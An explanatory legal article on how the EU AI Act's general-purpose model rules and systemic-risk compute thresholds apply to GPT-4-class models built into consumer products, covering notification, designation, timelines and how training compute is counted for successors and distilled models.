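# Systemic-risk duties under the EU AI Act for models of GPT-4-class compute built into consumer products

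## Which parts of EU law apply to an AI model inside a product?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. Most of the Act covers finished applications of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. One chapter covers the large models on which such applications run, and its heaviest duties fall on the companies behind the most capable models, where a fault or misuse could cause harm on a large scale. The Act calls that danger systemic risk. When such a model is inside a phone, a car or a toy that a different company makes, it is less obvious which rules apply and to whom.

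### Model, system and product

A child might ask a talking toy bear why the sky is blue. A microphone in the bear picks up the question, and the toy company's software sends it over the internet to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, which runs on another company's servers. The toy company's software then turns the model's answer into speech.

The law distinguishes several layers in the bear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture. The parameters are numbers, often billions of them, adjusted during training, and the architecture specifies how the computer combines them. The paper defines an AI system as the model plus other components, including an interface that takes questions and returns answers. In the bear, these components include the software that carries speech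 back and forth, the standing instructions to be friendly and avoid certain subjects, any filter that checks the replies, and the artificial voice. The plush, battery, microphone and loudspeaker make up the physical product.

Sun and colleagues proposed these definitions because they found the official ones inadequate. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and many of the model definitions relied on the system definitions. Article 3 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. The Act also defines general-purpose AI models, but not AI models in general. According to Recital 97, the notion of a general-purpose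 model should be set apart from that of an AI system "to enable legal certainty".

Where the line between a model and an application falls can decide who is at fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat for producing obscene material. The court blamed the application and cleared the underlying model because it found that components the developers had added around the model had caused it to produce the material.

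The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The rules for systems, in Chapters II to IV, set four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview: some uses are banned, high-risk uses carry heavy duties, limited-risk uses carry lighter ones, and the rest carry few or none. Chapter V covers general-purpose models. The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted systems by risk, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the chapter on models during the negotiations.

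So the bear can fall under two sets of AI rules at once, with a different company responsible for each. Chapter V still applies to the company that trained the model when the model is built into a toy. Recital 97 states that the model rules should also apply when a model forms part of an AI system. The toy itself must also meet ordinary product law, which predates the Act.

### Who is who

Three parties are involved, and the Act calls two of them "provider". The provider of a model is the company that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. The provider of an AI system is whoever does the same with a system. The toy company is usually the provider of the system in the bear, but not of the model. Here, "model provider" means the company that provides the model, and "product company" means the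 one that provides the system. The third party is the user. A family with a talking bear has no duties under the Act, because it does not regulate purely personal use.

"Placing on the market" means making something available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list many ways to do this with a model. A company can offer it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests, offer it for download, copy it onto a customer's own machines, or put it into a mobile app. The bear's model therefore counts as placed on the market whether it runs on a distant server or on a chip inside the bear. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU. A developer in California that supplies a model to European toy makers is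 a model provider under the Act and must appoint a representative in the EU before supplying them.

The two companies also answer to different supervisors. The Commission alone enforces the model rules, through its AI Office. National authorities generally supervise systems, though the law firm Steptoe notes that amendments in 2026 put the AI Office in sole charge of most systems whose maker also developed the model. This change doesn't cover a toy company that buys its model from another company, unless both belong to the same corporate group.

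### Training compute, and why the law counts it

Chapter V has to sort models by capability, and it does so mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, a computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" is the format in which computers commonly store numbers with decimals). The total doesn't depend on how fast the chips are.

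Training compute typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so doubling both increases it about fourfold. One attraction for a regulator is that a single figure reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it.

The Commission counts compute differently depending on the purpose. When deciding whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only the computation that directly updates the parameters. When deciding whether a model belongs among those with systemic risk, it uses cumulative training compute, which as a general rule includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice answers, keeps the best 10 for training and never publishes any of them, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Tests that only measure what the model can do don't count.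 Neither does the computation used to answer the child's question, because that is use, not training. A cheap toy with a weak chip can therefore run on a model whose training compute is far above the highest threshold in the Act.

Recital 111 of the Act largely explains why it counts training compute when the concern is what a model can do. Systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities, but people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better only once it is on the market and in use. If the Act relied on that evidence, its duties would apply only after the product was released. Developers have to plan a large training run and reserve the machines in advance, so they can know before training ends, and usually before it begins, whether the total compute will cross a given threshold.

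Relying on compute sacrifices some accuracy, because compute measures what went into a model, and two developers can get quite different results from the same amount. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and has left open replacing it with something better. For now, it considers the alternatives worse. For instance, it did not think it feasible to list precisely the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to perform.

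### The two tiers of general-purpose models

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one with "significant generality", meaning that it does many different kinds of work well and that companies can build it into many kinds of system. This definition is hard to apply to a particular model, so the Commission added a rule of thumb in its guidelines. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

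The figure is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A recital of the Act names a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The Commission proposed a different value in its public consultation in spring 2025. It changed the figure after deciding that several of its reference models, which universities and research non-profits had trained for research only, did not represent the models the Act should cover. When the guidelines came out, The Stack reported in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold, and another 126 that might be.

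The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. Many consumer products use narrow models like this. If the bear uses one model to turn the child's speech into text and another to compose the reply, Chapter V may cover only the second. A model below the threshold still qualifies as general-purpose if it is capable across a wide range of tasks.

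The upper tier consists of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's plain-language description defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Act itself sets the compute threshold for this tier. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the relevant "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also place a model in this tier by decision.

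Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from the documentation duties, but only if the model is not classed as having systemic risk. According to the European Commission's published answers on the guidelines, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

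The tiers affect the toy company mainly through the model provider's duty to inform. Whatever the tier of the bear's model, its provider must offer the toy company documentation on matters such as the model's intended tasks, its prohibited uses and the technical requirements for building it in. But if the model is open-source and in the lower tier, the toy company may have to rely on what the developer has published.

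### The timetable

The rules for the two layers have come apart in time. The main dates, as they stand after the amendments of 2026, are these:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on certain AI practices start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter V starts to apply to model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce Chapter V; most of the Act's other rules start to apply |
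| 2 August 2027 | Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses of AI, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in products under EU safety law |

For the first year, nobody could enforce model providers' duties. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on schedule, and Stan (2026) reported in August, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, that it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of older models have longer to comply. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so the deadline for that model is August 2027. A company whose product runs on an older model may be relying on a supplier whose Chapter V duties are not yet due.

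The high-risk rules for systems were originally due to start earlier than the table shows. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first of them had been due to start. The legislators attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up supervision in the member states. According to the Parliament's briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard from the set by October 2026. The amendments did not change the start date of the model rules.

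If the AI model in a toy bear on sale in December 2026 came onto the EU market after 2 August 2025, the model's provider must already comply with all of Chapter V and risks a fine if it doesn't. The toy company must comply with the Act's bans and transparency rules, but any high-risk duties, if its system attracts them at all, are more than a year and a half away.

### Which texts bind

Only the articles and annexes of the Act are binding. The numbered recitals before them give the legislators' reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent site about the Act, explains that recitals do not bind on their own but that courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. The Commission's guidelines carry less legal weight than the recitals. They do not bind model providers, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the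 European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They matter in practice because the Commission imposes the fines and has said it will base its enforcement on them.

The rules described above therefore do not all carry the same legal weight. The 10^25 threshold is in an article, so a provider can argue that its own model is an exception but not that the number should have been higher. The clearest statement that model duties continue inside a product is in a recital. The 10^23 threshold is only in the guidelines, which the Commission can change without new legislation. A developer whose model is just above that threshold could argue that the model is not general-purpose, and if the dispute reached the Court, it would be decided from the wording of Article 3, which does not mention a number of operations.

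## Does GPT-4-class training compute make a model one with systemic risk?

GPT-4-class training compute makes a model one with systemic risk unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the Article 51 threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider of a GPT-4-class model now has a stronger argument against that classification because newer models have far surpassed GPT-4, but it must meet the systemic-risk duties until the Commission agrees.

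### The two routes in Article 51

A general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Scientific Panel. The panel is a body of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office.

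Under the first route, classification is automatic. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as classified as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and the provider must comply from then on. Someone must still assess whether the model matches the most advanced models. Article 51 refers only to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", and the Commission had not yet specified any when it published the guidelines in July 2025. Its Joint Research Centre had been working on the problem with outside experts since September 2024, and the European Commission (2025) released six reports from that work, on how to categorise models and how to tell when they might pose systemic risks.

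The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The usual estimate for a GPT-4-class model is about twice that threshold. The legal total also includes fine-tuning and some other computation, which can only raise it.

The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't go through the full legislative procedure. The European Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still sets the figure at 10^25.

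### Telling the Commission

Providers must report their own models. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives them two weeks from the day the model meets the requirement or the day it becomes known that it will. The second date usually comes first because developers plan their compute in advance. The Commission expects them to estimate total compute before a large training run begins and to notify if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

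Suppose that on 1 March a developer settles on a training plan that will take 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and starts training on 1 April. Its notification is due by 15 March, before training begins. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify, but it must keep track of its actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle, because further training could take the total over the threshold.

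The notification gives the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describes how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. At that precision, the provider of a model at 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, would report 1.0 × 10^25. The provider sends the documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, a platform that keeps them confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

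As worded, Article 52's notification duty covers every model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute the developer used. The Commission reads it more narrowly. Unless a delegated act adds benchmarks or changes the thresholds, the Commission recognises only two triggers: the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and a separate compute test for companies that modify another developer's high-capability model. If a developer matched the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, its model would count as one with systemic risk under the wording of Article 51 and the developer would owe the corresponding duties, but on the Commission's reading it would not have to notify.

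A provider whose model is above the compute threshold gains little by not notifying the Commission. If the Commission finds out, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider for failing to notify. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition for systemic risk, even if the Commission makes its decision much later.

### Arguing a model out of the tier

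A provider that thinks its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk tier can send its reasons with the notification. Under Article 52(2), it has to show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and asks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so raising a reasonable doubt may not be enough.

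The provider can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but does not pose a systemic risk.

For the first, the Commission wants benchmark results. It also strongly advises providers to send any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how they selected the data, which tools they expect the model to use and how much text it can handle at once. If training hasn't finished, providers can submit forecasts, such as extrapolations from the scores of smaller models. This is awkward because they must predict that a model they are about to spend a great deal of money on will fall well short of the leading models.

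The second line of argument is narrower than it looks, because the Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to find that a model poses no systemic risks. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions about weapons and adds a filter, the Commission still considers the model to pose systemic risks, which the provider must go on assessing and reducing. The refusals and the filter count towards that duty. Otherwise, good safeguards would release the provider from the obligation to keep them.

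Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision and hear its reply. The provider may see the file, and the final decision must give reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps, and the duties continue in the meantime. A rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model met the condition, while an acceptance ends them only from the day the provider learns of it. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it emerges that the Commission relied on seriously incomplete or misleading information.

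### Has a GPT-4-class model fallen behind?

The best argument against classifying such a model as one with systemic risk in 2026 rests on the words "most advanced". The European Commission expects the level of capabilities they describe to rise as models improve, and it compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. It also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, and this model exceeds it by only a factor of two.

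In September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A model that performs as GPT-4 did in 2023 does not match these newer models, and its provider should have little trouble showing that.

But developers have learned to get more out of the same amount of compute, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could be far more capable than GPT-4 was. Its provider would have to rely on the model's own scores, because showing that rivals now use more compute would not settle the question.

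The wording of Article 52 is a harder obstacle. It refers to exceptions and to a model's "specific characteristics", but every model is eventually overtaken. If that were enough, most models a little above 10^25 would qualify, and the exception would leave the rule with little effect. The Act also already lets the Commission move the threshold if it becomes outdated. However, the guidelines expressly allow a provider to argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, which are judged against the current leading models. The Commission decides first, so a provider with weak benchmark scores has a fair chance, though a court could be stricter.

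The Act allows a provider to present these arguments "with" its notification. A provider that notified in 2025, when its model was competitive, has no express procedure for raising them once the model is no longer competitive. Article 52(5) allows requests for reassessment, but only for models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, worry about the opposite outcome, which they call the "moving target problem". As new models appear, older ones lose their classification although their risks and uses haven't changed. When progress stalls, it also becomes unclear which models are the most advanced. This seems a valid criticism of the definition, but it applies less to models above 10^25, because the presumption has no expiry date and an old model doesn't leave the tier automatically. This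 matters for consumer products, which can stay in use for many years. If a car made in 2026 still runs on the same GPT-4-class model in 2032, and the provider has never won an exemption, the model remains in the tier under the present rules.

GPT-4 itself is a special case because OpenAI has until August 2027 to comply. If OpenAI still offers GPT-4 in the EU at that point and only then notifies the Commission, the Commission would compare it with the best models of 2027.

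### Does anyone have to prove the risk?

So far, high-impact capabilities, actual or presumed, have been enough to put a model in the systemic-risk tier. Hacker and colleagues argue that this misreads the Act, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on one another's products. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, safety and fundamental rights. On their reading, a model belongs in the tier only if it has the capabilities and also presents such a risk. Otherwise, they object, a model would qualify merely by being among the best, even if near-perfect guardrails meant it posed no systemic risk.

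The Commission's guidelines, by contrast, treat either condition in Article 51 as sufficient. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) does the same in a passing remark, which describes systemic risk as emerging from the high-impact capabilities themselves.

Article 51 supports the Commission. A model "shall be classified" in the tier if it meets "any" of the conditions, and neither condition mentions a separate finding of risk. Article 52 gives some support to Hacker and colleagues, since it lets a provider accept that its model has high-impact capabilities and still try to show that it presents no systemic risks, which would make no sense if capabilities and risk were the same thing. But if the provider fails, the model counts as one with systemic risk under Article 52(3). So even if risk is a separate element, the burden is on the provider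 of a GPT-4-class model to disprove it, and it can't do so with guardrails if the Commission's view of safety measures is correct.

The dispute has more practical bite over the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings:

- The whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must exist only in the most advanced models. Hardly any category would pass, because older models present the same kinds of risk.
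- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones.
- The risk need only come from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if many other models can do it too.

They would prefer a definition as open as the third, but they conclude that the second fits the Act best. Models of every size make things up, so under the second definition, talking toys that confidently tell children false things would not be a systemic risk, however many there were, unless the most advanced models made the problem markedly worse. This definition also helps the provider of an ageing GPT-4-class model, which can argue that much weaker models now make the same harms possible.

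No court is reported to have decided any of this. Carey argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the Act builds the uncertainty into the law by making systemic risk a flexible category. The first scholarly commentary devoted to these provisions appeared in 2026. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

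### Designation below the line

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It can also designate a GPT-4-class model after accepting the provider's argument that the model doesn't present systemic risk.

Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must take into account. The first three, as reproduced on Better Regulation's *Annex XIII* page, are the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its data set, and the computation used to train it, which can be estimated from the cost of training. Others include the model's inputs and outputs, its benchmark performance, its autonomy and its access to tools. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission adds that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", referring to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

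The last two criteria concern the model's reach, and they are the ones that make its use in consumer products relevant. The Commission must consider whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Annex presumes such an impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

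Passing 10,000 business users establishes only one of the seven criteria for placing a model in the systemic-risk tier, and the Commission "may" designate the model but doesn't have to. Recital 111, in the European Commission's edition, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria.

Two hypothetical models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, show how the criteria treat different kinds of business. The first has 12,000 small European firms as registered customers, which use it to write letters and answer emails, so the presumption of high market impact applies. The second has one customer, a phone maker that has built it into 40 million phones sold in the EU. The presumption doesn't apply because one business user is far below the threshold of 10,000. Yet the second model probably reaches far more people, and the Commission could still find that it has a high market impact. The Commission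 could also count the phones' owners as end-users. It is less clear whether they are "registered" end-users if they have accounts only with the phone maker, because the Annex doesn't specify with whom end-users must be registered.

Article 51 covers models with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the top models, and the "or" suggests that the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports this reading, since it counts models with "an equivalent impact". However, Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and the provider of a modest model in 40 million phones would surely object that popularity is not a capability. Hacker and colleagues consider the Annex still too closely tied to the most advanced models, and fear that the Act will miss smaller systems that are deeply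 embedded in critical infrastructure. Reach is therefore most likely to be decisive for a model that is already fairly capable, which describes a GPT-4-class model in a popular product quite well.

Under designation, unlike the presumption, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it needs objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

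### The case of ESM3

The fullest argument for using this power concerns ESM3, a family of protein-design models unrelated to consumer products. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's provider should bear the systemic-risk duties because the model might help somebody make a biological weapon.

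They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged whether ESM3 could make each one easier. They concluded that it could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these are judgements based on the model's documentation, not measurements. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger.

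ESM3's reported training compute is 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the 10^25 threshold, so Qureshi and colleagues turned to the criteria in Annex XIII. The annex lists biological sequences as an example of a type of input, and they present ESM3 as a leading model in its field. They think these criteria would give the Commission grounds to designate it as a model with systemic risk.

Only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk, and ESM3 does not fit the Commission's guidelines for one because it generates proteins rather than language, images or video. The guidelines also list models of "physical systems" among their examples of models too narrow to count. Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 performs many different tasks within biology and that the Act never defines "generality", but they conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way.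 They suggest that the Commission read the definition more broadly and then designate ESM3, or revise its guidelines, or that legislators amend Article 51 so that a model can be classified as having systemic risk without being general-purpose.

They also attribute their compute figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download, but the figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (a small unit of training data), training the smallest version once on the 771 billion tokens they report would need only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. If the published figure is for the largest version, the downloadable one, which worries them most, probably fails the Commission's 10^23 criterion as well as the one about language.

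A chatbot model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP generates language and far exceeds 10^23 FLOP, so the Commission could apply the Annex XIII criteria for systemic risk directly.

### The missing list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced that it has designated or exempted any model.

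The means to do so exist. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release about enforcement starting on 2 August, reported that the Scientific Panel had recently held its first meeting but mentioned no list. The panel met again on 23 November, for the first time in person, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

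The AI Office evidently has its own view of which models are in the tier. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office expected all of them to have checked the criteria for systemic risk already. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received requests and that the Commission declined to comment on which versions of models are available in the EU.

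A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is in the systemic-risk tier whether or not the Commission has named it, so the same providers owe the duties even without a published list. Without the list, though, it is harder for a toy or phone company to find out whether its supplier's model is in the tier. The notifications are confidential, so the company has to ask the supplier or try to estimate the training compute itself.

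## How is the threshold applied to successors and smaller versions of a model?

After releasing a model, developers often retrain it on newer data, adapt it for particular jobs, and make smaller versions that are cheaper to run or fit on a car's computer. Whether such a version belongs in the systemic-risk tier depends on the Commission's rules for what counts as one model and which computation counts toward its total. A version that reuses the old model's parameters keeps the old model's full total. A small model trained from scratch, using the old model only for its outputs, can have a much lower total, though the guidelines leave some doubt about whether it is legally a separate model.

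### One pre-training run, one model

Training a large language model usually begins with one long run on a huge body of text, which gives the model its general abilities. The European Commission's guidelines call this the large pre-training run. Shorter stages follow, such as fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples so that it follows instructions or does a particular job well. Under paragraphs 22 to 24 of the guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Anything the provider then does to the model, or has done on its behalf, is part of the same model's life, both before and after release. Changes another company makes independently come under a separate test.

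Developers distil models, quantise them (store the parameters less precisely to save memory) and merge the parameters of several versions. The Commission chose to read "model" broadly because it is hard to tell which of these steps creates a new model.

Suppose a developer releases a model in January, trains it further on recent news in May and adapts it for talking toys in September, giving it a new name each time. On the Commission's reading, these are all the same model. The developer keeps that model's documentation up to date and continues a single assessment of its systemic risks, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Presumably it also notifies the Commission only once.

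The Commission had first considered a narrower rule. In April 2025 the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed that a provider's own changes to a model with systemic risk would create a distinct model if they used more than a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a new "version" if they used less. The final text dropped that test for the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, concludes that later work by the original provider is "never a new model". If a developer put another 4 × 10^24 FLOP into its GPT-4-class model, the draft would have treated the result as a second model with its own documentation and risk assessment, whereas under the final text the developer updates the existing ones.

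If all versions of a model count as one model, later updates can also bring older versions into the systemic-risk category. Suppose a model starts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and gets three updates of 4 × 10^23 FLOP each. The third update takes the total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold, and the model now counts as having systemic risk. That includes the first release, which a toy company may have built into a teddy bear and never updated. The Commission does not discuss this case. A provider could fairly object that the first release has had no further training since it came out.

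A similar problem arises when a developer makes several variants from one base model. Suppose the base model takes 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and two variants, one for programming and one for speech, take another 10^24 each. Each variant's total is 9.5 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold, but the total is 1.05 × 10^25 if the two count as one model. The guidelines don't address this case directly. Their general rule is that compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities. That favours counting the variants separately, because the speech variant gained nothing from the programming examples.

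These rules come from guidelines that exist in more than one version. The Commission published the July 2025 text, C(2025) 5045, as a draft whose content it had approved. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary written at the University of Trento, dates the guidelines to November 2025, when a version reportedly numbered C(2025) 7719 appeared. The summary gives the same lifecycle rule, thresholds and deadlines as the July text. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offers the guidelines in 24 languages, still dates them 18 July and lists no changes. There is no sign that the substance changed. The paragraph numbers are less reliable, since some cross-references are wrong even within the July text. For example, it cites paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training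 compute", which is in paragraph 118. The numbers cited here, paragraphs 22 to 24 and 118 to 122, are from the July text.

### What goes into the total

Recital 111 of the Act counts computation from activities that are meant to improve a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", and names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. Techniques change too fast for a complete list, so the European Commission adds examples on each side to its general rule:

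| Counts | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the parameters | Tests of the finished or half-finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| The training behind existing weights that the developer reuses or merges | The training of a parent model, which the new model learns to imitate through distillation |
| Writing synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
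| | Research and failed experiments that help only through what the staff learn from them |
| | The training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers |

The Commission evidently counts training that a provider does after a model's first release, because it tells providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's entire lifecycle, which it defines to include the time the model is on the market. Although the words "prior to deployment" might seem to exclude this later training, the Commission's view is sensible, because a provider that retrains a model in May does so before it deploys the May version.

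The rule on existing weights prevents a developer from resetting the count by starting from a model it already has. It also covers merging. If a developer separately trains two models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and averages their weights, the merged model has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold even though neither original was. The count is less clear when the two models share a base model. Suppose the base took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and each model then had 5 × 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning. Adding the two models' totals gives 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but that counts the base run twice. All the training together took only 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and since Article 51 refers to the amount of computation used for training, the lower figure is surely right.

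Compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer later discards may count towards the threshold, depending on the reason. It counts if the developer rejected the data while selecting the best samples, but the Commission excludes compute spent on failed experiments in generating data. If a developer spends months producing practice dialogues, finds them useless, deletes them all and starts again with a better method, only the second attempt counts. It will not always be obvious whether the discarded data came from a failed experiment or a wasteful selection process, and the provider makes the initial judgment.

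The exception for public data is odder. The Commission explains that such data may be indistinguishable from other public material, but a developer that generated the data itself can tell the difference. As worded, the exception covers that developer too, so it could lower a model's total by publishing its own synthetic data. It might not have to publish the samples it discarded, because the instruction to count them applies to models trained on data that is "not publicly accessible". The AI Office could reply that the discarded samples never became public. Either way, the developer would be giving competitors valuable training data, which probably makes this less appealing.

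### Three successors to a GPT-4-class model

Three hypothetical successors show how much these rules matter. The original model was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over twice the threshold.

The developer makes the first successor by training the same weights further on newer text and examples of spoken conversation. This uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Since the total never goes down, further training can't take this line of models out of the tier. Quantising can't either, because the smaller file contains the same trained weights at lower precision.

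The second is a new and much smaller model, a "student" that the developer trains from scratch to run in cars. It has 2 × 10^10 parameters and learns from 10^13 tokens of text. At six operations per parameter for each token, that comes to

6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The old model serves as the teacher and writes half of the training text, 5 × 10^12 tokens, which the developer keeps private. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of the cost of training on one, since the teacher only runs forwards and adjusts nothing. Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and the teacher uses 2.8 × 10^11 of them, its active parameters. Its writing therefore costs

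2 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The student's total is 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. More than two thirds of the total comes from running the teacher. The 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher is not counted. Counting it would bring the student's total to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

In another common form of distillation, the teacher model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in existing training text, and the student learns to reproduce those probabilities. The Commission excludes the computation used to train the teacher but not the computation used to run it, which should probably count under the general rule. Running the teacher on all 10^13 tokens would add 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the student's total to 6.8 × 10^24, also below the 10^25 threshold.

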